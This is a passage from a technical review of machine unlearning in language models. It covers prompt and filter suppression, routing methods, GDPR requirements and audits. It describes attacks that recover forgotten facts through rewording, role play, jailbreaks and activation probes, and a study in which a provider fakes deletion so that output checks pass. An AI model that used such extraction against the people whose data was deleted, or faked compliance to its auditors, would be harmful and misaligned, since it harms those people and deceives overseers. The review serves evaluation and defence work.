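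The small models normally must share the large model's vocabulary, because the correction pairs scores token by token. Merchant and Levy relax this requirement by converting each small-model token to text and finding the large-model tokens that match it. If there is no exact match, they shorten the text until there is one. With this method, small models from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families performed almost as well as those from the large model's own family.

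Running two extra models also increases the computation per token, by a factor of about $1 + 2n/N$ if the large model has $N$ weights and each small one has $n$. Two models with 1 billion weights each add about 29% for a large model with 7 billion weights, but only 3% for one with 70 billion. The relative increase is smallest for the largest models, which also take the most computation to retrain.

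*Unlearning in LLMs*, a 2026 survey, counts reversibility as an advantage of such corrections. It also notes that they leave the original parameters intact, so anyone who obtains the large model without the correction has the forgotten material too. ULD and UCD also require the operator to keep a small model trained to remember that material. Huang and colleagues criticise methods that store sensitive examples for use in prompts, and much the same objection applies to a model that has memorised them.

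Merchant and Levy train the large model to imitate its own corrected predictions on the forget set, so that the operator can then delete the small models. The resulting model kept most of the benefit on TOFU, and it leaked no more than a retrained model when the researchers sampled many replies to each question. But this training changes the weights, so only someone who could have used an ordinary unlearning method can do it.

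## Unlearning when only prompts and replies are available

A company that builds a product on another company's language model usually receives only text from it. If someone asks the company to keep a person's data out of the product, it can only change the prompt, change the reply, or send some questions elsewhere, because it can't retrain the model or correct its output scores. *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, adds that such a company often lacks the training data, so it has to rely on examples from users or on synthetic questions.

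All the methods in this section are forms of suppression, and they cover only the traffic that passes through the company's own software.

### Altered examples in the prompt

Language models can pick up a task from a few solved examples in the prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2023), in *In-Context Unlearning*, used the same ability to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain training examples. Suppose a model has learned from thousands of film reviews to label a review as positive or negative, and the writer of one positive review asks for its deletion. The method builds each prompt in three steps:

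1. It lists the deleted review with the wrong label, "negative".
2. It adds two to six other training reviews with their correct labels.
3. It adds the review that the user wants to classify, and the model predicts the label.

Models tend to be more confident about reviews they have trained on than about new ones. The wrong label lowers the model's confidence about the deleted review to roughly that of a model that never saw it, but the aim is not to make the model label the review wrongly. The correctly labelled reviews keep the correction from going too far. With only two of them, the deleted review was on average easier to detect than without any unlearning. The method also worked less well when Pawelczyk and colleagues kept the deleted review's correct label or changed a random review's label instead.

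The 2023 experiments on in-context unlearning measured success by trying to tell models that had unlearned an example from models that had never trained on it. The test was set to wrongly flag 1% of the models that had never trained on the example, so after perfect unlearning it would also flag only 1% of the unlearned models. With one to 20 deletions, in-context unlearning came close to this level and beat gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons. It was less convincing on SQuAD, a set of reading comprehension questions. Five deletions lowered the detection rate from 2.4% to 1.8% and accuracy from 72.0% to 68.7%. Ten deletions lowered the detection rate from 2.5% to 1.4%, but accuracy fell from 72.2% to 60.3%.

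The method swaps an example's answer for a wrong one, which is easy with labelled text such as film reviews. Pawelczyk and colleagues leave open how to handle text without labels, such as a page of a novel. The prompt also grows with every request, because each query must include all the deleted examples. If a review takes 60 tokens, 20 deletions add 1,200 tokens to every query, and 10,000 deletions add 600,000. In *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, Sanyal and Mandal (2025) measured a runtime of 9 seconds with 20 targets and 61 seconds with 200.

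There is also a privacy problem, because the company has to keep the data it was meant to delete and send it to the model with every query. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn that attackers may be able to reconstruct these prompts from the model's output.

### Instructions and filters

A guardrail is a control outside the model that changes what the model receives or what the user sees. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested very simple guardrails on Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They assumed that users ask about the forgotten subject out of curiosity and don't try to trick the system.

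The simplest guardrail is an instruction in front of every question. For Harry Potter, the instruction was to answer as if the model had never known the books. This halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further. Larger models followed the instruction better, and GPT-4 scored lower than any of the fine-tuned models, mostly by refusing to answer. But the instruction also affected unrelated tasks. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test with four options per question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 57.7% to 18.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

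On TOFU, a similar instruction did not change the replies. Thaker and colleagues therefore had a second model check each reply for information about any author on a list, and the user received a refusal if it found any. They compared this filter with a classifier trained on TOFU data and with a plain search for the authors' names. The table shows the percentage of forget questions that each filter blocked and the percentage of retain questions that still received a correct answer.

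| Filter | 2 authors: blocked | 2 authors: answered | 20 authors: blocked | 20 authors: answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95 | 99.8 | 92 | 99.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 83 | 75 | 93 | 21 |
| Trained classifier | 97 | 99 | 97 | 93 |
| Name search | 100 | 100 | 92 | 100 |

Llama-2-7B worked fairly well with two names, but with 20 it blocked most of the replies it should have let through. GPT-4 worked with both lists, though it may have had an advantage because it generated the TOFU data. Thaker and colleagues also point out that a hospital could not send patient records to an outside model for checking. The classifier avoids this problem but needs labelled examples, and the name search works only because nearly every TOFU question or answer includes the name of the author it is about.

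WMDP's answers are single letters, so a filter that reads only the reply cannot detect hazardous content. Thaker and colleagues instead had Llama-2-7B read the question. It first decided whether the question concerned subjects such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If it would not, the system told the main model to give a random wrong answer. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, still far above chance, and MMLU accuracy only from 58.1% to 56.6%. The filter partly succeeded because WMDP's questions are harder than ordinary exam questions. It could therefore block an advanced but harmless question about vaccines and let through a dangerous question in simple words.

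Small differences in wording may also matter a great deal. One instruction had no effect on TOFU, but *DRAGON* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tried a different one on a Llama-2-7B model trained on TOFU. With the 1% split, Model Utility fell from 0.63 to 0.41, and by the paper's measure the model kept almost none of its knowledge about the other authors.

Controls of this kind can treat users differently, an advantage that changes to the weights lack. In *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues want a model to give confidential information to authorised employees but withhold it from the public, depending on the context of the query.

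### Looking up a rule for each question

A company with thousands of deletion requests cannot put them all in one prompt, but it can store them and look up the few that apply to a given question. *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (2024) applied this approach to ChatGPT and Gemini. It stored confidentiality requirements for topics such as celebrities and works of fiction in an external knowledge base, and GPT-4o retrieved the relevant entries.

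*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) turns forget data into short rules. An embedding model converts each example into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The method then groups examples with similar lists and has a language model write one refusal rule per group. For instance, one rule covers requests for instructions to synthesise dangerous biological or chemical agents. The company can then discard the examples and keep only the rules and the centre of each group.

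A new question passes through two checks. The first is its average distance from the $k$ nearest centres:

$$d(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c}\big(1-\cos(e_x,c)\big)$$

Here $e_x$ is the question's embedding, $c$ is a centre, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. If the cosines for the two nearest centres are 0.8 and 0.6, the distance is (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3. With a threshold of 0.35, the question is close enough for the second check. A language model then reads the rules of the nearest groups and decides whether any rule applies. If one does, the user gets a refusal. Questions beyond the threshold skip this check and go straight to the model.

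With Llama-3-8B, the system refused 92.5% of the forget questions on TOFU's 10% split and 0.6% of the retain questions. When the questions were translated into Russian, it still refused 94.5% of the forget questions, while a trained classifier caught only 11.3%, but its refusals of retain questions rose to 4.9%. The system probably caught more forget questions than the classifier because its embedding model works across languages. When Pan and Wang added 20 requests one after another, the refusal rates for earlier requests hardly changed. Only the nearest rules enter the prompt, so its length doesn't grow with the number of requests.

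On WMDP, the system lowered Qwen3-14B's biosecurity accuracy from 79.6% to 27.1%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 74.7% to 73.1%. The forget data for the three subjects contain exactly as many examples as WMDP has test questions, so Pan and Wang apparently derived the rules from the same questions they tested on. This makes the result less informative, because a company that starts with only the name of a dangerous topic could not derive rules this way.

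DRAGON stores reworded versions of the forget questions instead of rules. For TOFU, its detector adds three signals: whether the question names a forgotten author, how closely it resembles a stored question, and whether a trained model classifies it as private. If the total exceeds a threshold, another model writes step-by-step instructions for answering without the forgotten information, and the system supplies invented facts. When asked about Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's parents, the main model then describes a writer and a police officer instead of a florist and a game developer. Unlike most methods, DRAGON doesn't need a retain set.

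Wang and colleagues compared their system with newer versions of the two older designs. The filtered-instruction version adds an instruction only to questions that a filter flags, and the in-context version assumes full knowledge of the forget data. Each cell gives accuracy on WMDP's biosecurity questions, then on MMLU.

| Method | Zephyr-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Yi-34B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.3 / 59.0 | 73.1 / 68.0 | 74.9 / 72.2 |
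| Filtered instructions | 63.6 / 57.9 | 45.1 / 68.0 | 43.4 / 61.0 |
| In-context unlearning | 51.1 / 58.6 | 52.8 / 68.0 | 57.2 / 72.2 |
| DRAGON | 25.3 / 58.9 | 26.2 / 68.0 | 31.5 / 72.2 |

Filtered instructions had almost no effect on Zephyr-7B but a large effect on the other two models. A guardrail that depends on the model following instructions may therefore stop working when the provider replaces the model, even if the target and data stay the same.

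### Several models in sequence

Sanyal and Mandal's method, agentic LLM unlearning (ALU), works on the reply and divides the task among four language models. The first answers the question without restriction. The second checks the answer for direct or indirect references to any name on a list of names to forget, and writes five cleaned versions of the reply for each name it finds. The third, GPT-4o, rates each version from 1 to 5 on how well it removes the target and stays useful. The fourth combines the best versions into a final reply, or refuses if their average rating is too low.

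The second model can catch references that a filter on the question would miss. In one example, a user asks how Viktor Krum enjoyed the Yule Ball in the Harry Potter books. The question doesn't mention Hermione Granger, but a full answer would, because she went with him. GPT-4o rated how well each system protected the target. On such indirect questions, the rating for a simple guardrail fell from 8.1 to 4.5, while ALU's stayed at 9.5. With the small model Llama-3.2-3B, ALU's rating fell from 8.5 to 6.0 when Sanyal and Mandal translated the questions into other languages.

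ALU needs only a list of names and worked with up to 1,000 of them. Its runtime stayed at about 36 seconds regardless of the number of names, while in-context unlearning was faster with up to 100 targets and slower with 200. But a name describes some targets poorly. When the list contained a chemical compound, ALU also withheld answers to questions only indirectly related to it. Sanyal and Mandal consider this desirable, but it might be a problem for users such as chemistry teachers. ALU's first model also writes out the forbidden information every time, so a failure in a later step can expose it.

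*AegisLLM* divides the work among an orchestrator, a deflector, a responder and an evaluator, and automatically improves their prompts. Checking the reply as well as the question seems worthwhile, since *Robust LLM Unlearning via Post Judgment and Multi-round Thinking* finds that filters checking only the question can leak badly when users combine several questions or add hostile text.

### Routing by the disagreement of two small models

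Controlled behavioral divergence (CBD), a routing method from Xie and colleagues (June 2026), sends questions about the target to a small model that never trained on the forget set, and all other questions to the main model. To recognise questions about the target, it compares two copies of the small model, a frozen reference and a probe. The probe is trained on the answers in the forget set, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on the retain set close to those of the reference. The two copies' predictions should then differ only on questions about the target.

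The router measures their disagreement with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are equal and grows as they differ. It computes the divergence in both directions and averages over a set of token positions $T(x)$:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|T(x)|}\sum_{t\in T(x)}\frac{1}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(t)}_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,p^{(t)}_{\text{probe}}\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(p^{(t)}_{\text{probe}}\,\|\,p^{(t)}_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big]$$

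For ordinary questions, these positions are in a reply that both copies score. For multiple-choice questions, they are near the end of the prompt, before the answer letter would appear.

Suppose the question is what Carmen Montenegro writes, and only two tokens can come next. The reference gives "historical" a probability of 0.2, and the probe, which has learned the answer, gives it 0.8. The divergence at this position is about 0.83. For an author in the retain set, the two probabilities might be 0.20 and 0.25, with a divergence of 0.007. The operator chooses a threshold $\tau$ by testing values on held-out forget and retain questions. If $s(x)$ is above $\tau$, the reference model answers. Otherwise, the main model does.

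The main model only has to accept a prompt and return text. But the operator needs full access to the small models and has to keep one that has memorised the forget set, as with ULD's assistant.

### Separating questions that look alike

Routing is difficult when forget and retain questions share a template, like the TOFU questions that ask for an author's full name and differ only in the birth details they give. Training a probe on the answer to one such question may also change its prediction for another, and the router would then divert both.

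The basic version of CBD tries to prevent this by protecting the retain set. It finds the patterns of internal activity that recur most strongly on retain questions and removes the corresponding part from every update that trains the probe on the forget set. This works when the two sets are easy to separate. But if they share a template, the removed part contains much of what the probe needs to learn about the target, so the probe hardly changes.

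The full version instead looks for changes to the weights that affect forget questions much more than retain questions. For this it uses Fisher matrices, which describe how much a model's predictions change when its weights move slightly in a given direction. CBD estimates one matrix for the forget set, $F_f$, and one for the retain set, $F_r$, from the gradients of individual examples. It then looks for directions $v$ with a large ratio

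$$\frac{v^{\top}F_f\,v}{v^{\top}(F_r+\mu I)\,v}$$

The numerator measures the effect on forget questions and the denominator the effect on retain questions. The small number $\mu$ keeps the denominator from getting too close to zero, and $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose one direction mainly affects how the model responds to "What is the full name of the author born in". It has an effect of 10 on forget questions and 9.9 on retain questions, so with $\mu = 0.1$ the ratio is 10/(9.9 + 0.1) = 1. Another direction mainly affects the response to one particular date of birth, with effects of 2 and 0.1 and a ratio of 2/(0.1 + 0.1) = 10. CBD ranks the second direction higher, even though its effect on forget questions is smaller, and restricts the forget set's changes to the probe to the directions with the highest ratios.

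### What CBD achieved

Xie and colleagues evaluated the router with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen forget question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen retain question. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to chance.

| TOFU split | Basic version | With the Fisher step |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9559 | 0.9931 |
| 5% | 0.5817 | 0.9872 |
| 10% | 0.4783 | 0.9599 |

The basic version worked on the smallest split but did no better than chance on the largest, where it identified 3% of the forget questions. With the Fisher step, the router identified 93% of them and misrouted 3% of the retain questions. Preparing the probe took at most about three minutes.

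The main comparison included eleven other methods: nine that change the weights (gradient ascent, DPO and NPO, each used alone or with one of two retain losses) and two that correct scores (ULD and offset unlearning). On the 10% split, the system's Model Utility was 74.90 on a 100-point scale, compared with 75.37 for the original model and 65.36 for the best of the other methods. The length-adjusted probability of the forgotten answers was 29%, close to the retrained reference's 33%. This is plausible because the small model that answers these questions, like the retrained reference, was never trained on the invented authors.

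On WMDP, accuracy over all three subjects fell from 50.95% to 25.68%, the lowest of any method compared. But MMLU accuracy also fell, from 59.01% to 52.67%. The small model has 1.1 billion weights and probably scores little better than chance on either test, so the low WMDP score also depends on the small model's poor accuracy. If it scores 25% on the diverted MMLU questions, and these are of average difficulty, the loss of 6.3 points means the router diverted about 19% of all MMLU questions. A more capable replacement would answer misrouted questions better, but probably dangerous ones too.

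None of the eleven methods compared with CBD works with text alone, so the results do not show whether CBD is better than a guardrail, a retrieval system or several models in sequence. Xie and colleagues also did not test reworded or translated questions. On WMDP, they trained the probe and set the threshold with 600 examples from the hazardous subjects but evaluated on the full question set, so they may have used some test questions to prepare the router.

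The design makes three assumptions that limit its generality. The operator must have both a forget set and a retain set, which a company with only a vague complaint may not have. The small models must not have trained on the forget set, though Xie and colleagues acknowledge that these models may still know related facts from elsewhere. This is a minor problem when the target is a private person but, as with UCD, a serious one when it is Harry Potter, because the replacement might answer the questions that the router diverts. Every question must also pass through the router. New deletion requests change the forget set, so the operator would presumably have to retrain the probe and reset the threshold. The experiments do not test a sequence of requests.

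### Rare targets and false alarms

The benchmarks contain a far higher share of questions about the target than ordinary traffic would. Suppose 10 of 10,000 questions concern a person who asked for deletion, and a router catches 95% of those questions and misroutes 5% of the rest. It would divert 9 or 10 relevant questions and about 500 unrelated ones, so fewer than 2% of the diverted questions would concern the person. To raise that share to half, the router would have to misroute no more than about 0.1% of unrelated questions.

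With CBD's rates on TOFU's 10% split, the same traffic would produce about 9 correct diversions and 300 false ones. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a private person, because TOFU's retain questions closely resemble its forget questions. Most real traffic would be easier to tell apart from questions about that person, and CBD's scores on TOFU's questions about world facts did not change. The false diversions would mainly affect people who ask about similar subjects, such as another author from the same city.

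A topic with unclear boundaries is harder to route correctly. If ordinary traffic resembled MMLU, a misrouting rate of 19% would divert about 1,900 of the 10,000 questions. Raising the threshold would reduce this number but let through more questions about the target. The harm from a false alarm also depends on the design. Users can see a refusal and rephrase the question, but they may not notice when CBD returns an answer from a much weaker model.

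A second check can reduce false alarms without much delay. With Llama-3-8B, Pan and Wang's system refused 5.0% of MMLU questions when it used only the distance to the nearest centres, and 27.4% when the language model instead checked every question against rules. Using both checks lowered the refusal rate to 3.1%. Most harmless questions never reached the second check, so the average time per MMLU question was 45 milliseconds, compared with 41 for the distance check alone.

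## Weight changes and suppression under the same tests

Researchers usually test suppression and weight changes separately, with different models and measures, so readers can rarely tell from the published scores which works better. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026) compares six methods under the same evaluation. All six were applied to the same Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct model, which had been trained on all 200 fictional authors in TOFU. Four of the methods change the weights. Of the other two, SPUL adds trained vectors to the prompt, and in-context unlearning adds examples with wrong answers.

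| Method | Forget Quality, 1% split | 5% split | 10% split | Model Utility, 10% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

The test behind Forget Quality is more sensitive on larger splits, so the table does not support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that the prompt-based methods collapse as the forget set grows. By the usual approximation, SPUL's scores correspond to a gap between its curve and the retrained reference's of about 0.22 on the 1% split and 0.14 on the 10% split. For in-context unlearning, the gap falls from 0.20 to 0.12. This does not mean that the methods improved, since chance alone produces larger gaps in small samples. But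 with 400 questions, the test clearly distinguishes both prompt-based methods from the reference, but not the other four methods.

The ranking was less clear on a membership inference test, where the ideal score is zero. SimNPO came closest to zero on every split, but on the 1% split NPO scored 29.4, further from zero than SPUL (−22.9) or in-context unlearning (−25.4).

### Recovering facts by asking differently

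Forget Quality compares the probabilities of prepared answers, so it does not measure what a persistent user can get a model to write. To measure that, Gupta and colleagues had a second model reword the 40 forget questions of the 1% split in eight styles, such as role play, claims of authority and texts to complete, and revise attempts that failed. A judge model trained on TOFU scored each reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

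The attacks succeeded in 72.8% of tests against NPO, 74.7% against SimNPO, 75.3% against AltPO and 84.3% against RMU, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning. Multiple-choice wordings succeeded least often, at rates between 45% and 70%. Text-completion prompts succeeded in 95% of tests against RMU, but in no more than 77.5% against the other methods. The methods also tended to fail on different questions, since the correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was at most 0.29.

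These rates are hard to interpret without the rate for a retrained reference, which Gupta and colleagues do not report. In their main example, the SimNPO model gave Kuwait City as Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, which a model that had never seen his biography might guess from his name. But the AltPO model named the Prix Goncourt as his award, and the NPO model repeated a long sentence about another author's parents word for word, and these replies can't be lucky guesses. Some knowledge therefore survived, but probably less than the rates suggest.

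The judge also made mistakes. One researcher checked ten replies without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge on seven. The judge counted two wrong answers as recoveries, including one that gave Al-Kuwaiti's parents the wrong occupations. It also missed a correct disclosure, which it scored at 0.190, just below the cutoff. Over all 1,280 replies, its scores correlated strongly with ROUGE (0.924), but ROUGE can also reward a wrong answer that repeats the right sentence structure.

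Plain questions in seven other languages recovered far less. Only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) passed the threshold, which here was a ROUGE score above 0.3. The rate was 10% in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. But there are no figures for the original model, which may never have been able to answer in some of these languages. The rates were also almost the same for all four methods, so they may depend more on the questions than on the unlearning.

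The study covers one small model and one benchmark, and the attacks cover only two forgotten authors. Gupta and colleagues excluded the prompt-based methods from the attacks because these had such low Forget Quality on the larger splits. But they ran the attacks on the 1% split, where both prompt-based methods had passed the usual threshold of 0.05. The results show that a high Forget Quality does not guarantee resistance to questioning, but they leave open whether weight changes resist it better than suppression does.

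### Whether suppression counts as unlearning

Liu and colleagues argued in 2024 that methods acting on the input may not produce genuinely unlearned models and may also give weaker results. Their argument can be set out in five steps:

1. Unlearning means removing the target's influence from the model, along with the abilities that depend on it.
2. A prompt or filter leaves the weights as they were. At most, it changes the model's temporary state while the model processes a text.
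3. The target's influence therefore remains in the model.
4. Some other input may still bring out what remains. In earlier research on adversarial inputs, defences that merely hid a model's weaknesses gave a false sense of security until attackers adapted.
5. Suppression should therefore be easier to defeat than a change to the weights.

The first three steps are sound if one accepts the definition, and step 4 is plausible. But step 5 does not follow from them, because it compares suppression with weight changes, which the other steps don't cover. It needs the further premise that weight changes remove what suppression leaves behind. Liu and colleagues' own evidence casts doubt on this premise. They cite the same studies of jailbreaking (prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions) against input-based methods and, elsewhere in the paper, against existing unlearning methods in general.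 They also mention that storing a model's changed weights at lower precision can make it reproduce copyrighted text again.

A provider could respond that the weights are irrelevant if nobody outside the company can access them. Suppose a woman wants a chatbot to stop revealing her address. If every user goes through the provider's software, and that software keeps the address out of every reply, she has what she asked for, even if the weights still contain the address.

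The reply holds only if the filter withstands hostile questions as well as ordinary ones. The provider must also keep the filter running for every product built on the model, including later versions trained from the same weights, and keep control of the weights. The complaint must also be about what the model reveals. If the woman objects to the company holding her data in any form, a filter does not resolve her complaint. Where all these conditions hold, the remaining disagreement is mostly about the word "unlearning".

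### What weight changes leave behind

The premise missing from the argument against suppression can be tested. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) made several models unlearn text, fine-tuned the models briefly and measured what they recovered. They call forgetting reversible if fine-tuning restores accuracy on the forget set, and catastrophic if unlearning also ruins accuracy on retained text.

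After a single unlearning request, forgetting was mild and easy to reverse. Yi-6B originally had an accuracy of 78.9% on the target data, a collection of scientific abstracts and computer code. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changed predictions on retained text lowered this to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set then raised it to about 77%. The model's internal activations hardly changed throughout.

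The next table gives accuracy before unlearning, after unlearning and after fine-tuning, for a long series of requests. The fine-tuning data were the forget texts in the first two rows and unrelated texts in the last row.

| Method | Forget texts | Retained texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, low learning rate | 78.9 / 9.1 / 80.0 | 65.5 / 6.2 / 65.0 |
| Gradient ascent, high learning rate | 78.9 / 0.0 / 2.1 | 65.5 / 0.0 / 1.8 |
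| Changes to selected weights only | 78.9 / 27.8 / 31.5 | 65.5 / 51.4 / 53.5 |

In the first row, the recovery on the forget texts is weaker evidence of suppression than the recovery on the retained texts, because the fine-tuning data included the forget texts. Xu and colleagues do not compare this recovery with how fast a model that had never seen those texts would learn them. The model regained almost all its accuracy on the retained texts although they were not in the fine-tuning data, so gradient ascent must have suppressed that ability without erasing it. In the main experiments, fine-tuning on 10% of the forget set was also enough to restore performance, which is hard to explain if the model had to learn the other 90% from scratch.

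In the second row, fine-tuning could not undo the forgetting, but the model had lost everything else as well. Only the method in the last row, which changes the most influential weights, combined lasting forgetting with moderate damage. Xu and colleagues call this result "seemingly" irreversible. The qualifier is justified because they fine-tuned this model only on retained or unrelated texts, and an attacker who had some of the forgotten material might recover more.

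Weight changes gave some protection against users who can only send prompts. In models that had collapsed but could still recover, jailbreaks and examples in the prompt did not restore the knowledge, but fine-tuning did. This success is limited because those models could no longer do much else either.

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) looks for forgotten answers inside the model without retraining its layers. It first shows mathematically how an answer can disappear from the output but remain in the activations. A language model's last step multiplies the final activation by a matrix to give each token a score. Suppose the activation has two numbers and the matrix rows for three possible tokens are (2, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 1). Increasing the second number by 3 raises every score by 3, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. The second number could therefore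 encode a forgotten answer that doesn't affect any reply but could still be recovered with a different matrix.

Their theorem states this in terms of information:

$$I(S;R)\;\ge\;\tfrac{1}{2}\log\Big(1+\frac{N(\mu_S)}{\tau^2}\Big), \qquad I(S;Z\mid C)\;\le\;\varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\mu_S)$$

$S$ is the sensitive content, $R$ the activation, $Z$ the next token and $C$ the text so far. $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Along one direction in the activations, $\mu_S$ is the average position for a given content, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of random noise. $N(\mu_S)$ measures the spread of these average positions and equals their variance if they follow a normal distribution. The number $\varepsilon$ is zero if moving along this direction changes all token scores equally, as in the example.

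Suppose the positions are normally distributed with a variance of 3, the noise has a variance of 1, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The activation then contains at least ½ log 4 = 0.69 nats (one bit) of information about the content, while the next token contains at most 0.01 × 3 = 0.03 nats. An unlearning method can reduce the information in the next token by adjusting only the last matrix.

The theorem shows that such a gap is possible. To test whether it occurs in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a new output matrix, called a probe, at each layer of an unlearned model, using 80% of the forget questions for training and the rest for testing. One question from MUSE's news articles asked in which year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John. The NPO model answered 2004 and the SimNPO model 2000, but probes on a late layer of each model produced the correct answer, 2005.

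On TOFU, MUSE and WMDP, the probes generally recovered more than the models revealed in their replies. RMU did better than NPO and SimNPO on WMDP's multiple-choice questions but leaked considerably more when a probe could write free answers. Li and colleagues had found RMU robust to probes, but theirs were simpler and only chose between options. As in the attacks by Gupta and colleagues, the main results lack a retrained reference. A probe trained on most of the questions about a TOFU author may also learn some facts from those questions, so its score may overstate what the model retained.

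The proposed remedy, PARS, trains probes to recover the forget data while training the model to make them fail. After the researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on a few of the forgotten news articles, the score for verbatim continuation was 26.8 with PARS and 41.3 with SAM, a method designed to resist such fine-tuning. The paper calls this a 61% reduction, but a drop from 41.3 to 26.8 is 35%. On TOFU, sampling 64 replies per question still produced a leakage score of 73.7 with PARS, compared with 84.3 before unlearning.

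Step 5 is therefore not true in general. Many weight changes, much like suppression, leave the knowledge in the model and make it harder to express. The argument still has some force, because a filter leaves the original knowledge intact, while a weight change may damage it.

### Where suppression is enough

Suppression has few drawbacks for a company that buys access to a model through an API, because the company's exposure comes from what its own product shows customers. The company can reduce that exposure with a filter on the product, even if the model's provider does nothing.

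Suppression can also help the provider, for example by blocking a person's address within hours while engineers prepare a more lasting solution. A filter may be adequate when users are only curious, but hazardous biology is a harder case because one determined user could cause serious harm.

Suppression cannot protect released weights, since anyone who downloads them can run the model without the suppression. That leaves weight changes, but downloaders can also fine-tune the model, and many current methods fail to withstand this. A developer planning such a release would do better to leave the material out of the training data.

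Hidden controls can also serve purposes other than privacy. *Nullify* (2026) presents a method that steers a model's activations away from memorised content without changing the weights, and warns that an operator could use the same method to hide public events or known flaws of the model. It recommends that operators publish the categories of content they suppress. This is sensible for categories such as bomb-making instructions, but a public list of people who asked for deletion would expose the people whose privacy the deletion was meant to protect.

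### What European authorities require

Whether suppression satisfies the law depends partly on whether a trained model contains personal data. As Ren and colleagues summarise it, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand erasure when the data are no longer necessary, the processing was unlawful or the person withdraws consent. If the data were public, the company must also take reasonable steps to inform others who process them.

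In 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority took the position that language models store no personal data. *Development and deployment of AI models in a GDPR compliant way* (2024) reproduces this position, under which people can demand erasure only from the inputs and outputs of the system around the model, not from the model itself. A good output filter might then be the most that a person can demand.

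The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, was more cautious. In December 2024 it issued an opinion, requested by the Irish authority, on when an AI model counts as anonymous. According to the summary in *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment*, authorities have to decide this case by case. A model is anonymous only if there is an "insignificant" likelihood that someone could extract personal data from it, or that its output will contain personal data from the training set.

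An output filter directly addresses only the output half of this test. The recovery experiments are more relevant to the other half than Forget Quality is, because they try to extract the data. But their percentages can't be applied directly. An authority would have to decide what rate is insignificant and which attacks are realistic, and few outsiders could train a probe on the activations of a model that runs only on its provider's computers.

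Fox Rothschild's *What happens if an AI model is developed* (2024) lists the remedies authorities can impose when a developer has trained a model on unlawfully processed data: fines, temporary limits on processing, erasure of some people's data or the whole dataset, and deletion of the model. Deletion must be proportionate, which depends partly on whether the developer could retrain the model. Better unlearning, if it works, could therefore benefit developers by giving authorities an alternative to deletion.

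Privacy International's *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* calls it unacceptable to rely on untested technology such as machine unlearning to fulfil people's rights. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) warns of "shallow unlearning", which gives a false sense of privacy while the data remain in the model, and argues that this falls short of the GDPR. That standard is stricter than the EDPB's test, which depends on how likely the data are to be obtained from the model.

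Laboratory results also tell us little about commercial practice. *Nullify* evaluates only on TOFU and MUSE, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their findings still need validation in production-scale systems. Neither paper can show whether any developer uses unlearning in a product, or how well it would work there. A company that claims to use it would need to provide its own evidence.

### How an outsider could check a claim

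A person who has asked for deletion can question the model to check whether it still produces her data. If it does, that is good evidence that the deletion failed, unless the model could have inferred the data from other sources. Not finding her data is only weak evidence of deletion, because the provider may have installed a filter for exactly her questions. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) separates checks of a model's behaviour from checks of its internal parameters, and notes that users or authorities may delegate verification to an independent third party.

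Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, showed that a provider can easily fake the behaviour in image classifiers. When asked to delete particular pictures, their fake system detected those pictures and returned predictions typical of pictures it had never trained on. For requests to delete a whole category, they retrained only the final layer. In both cases the layers that represent the image stayed the same, yet the deletion passed output-based checks about 97% of the time.

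Their alternative requires the provider to run the original and the supposedly unlearned model in an environment where the auditor can read the activations, but not the weights. For each deleted picture, the auditor measures four things:

- whether different units are now active,
- how far the activation has moved,
- whether the most similar pictures are still the same ones, and
- how closely the picture still fits with others of its category.

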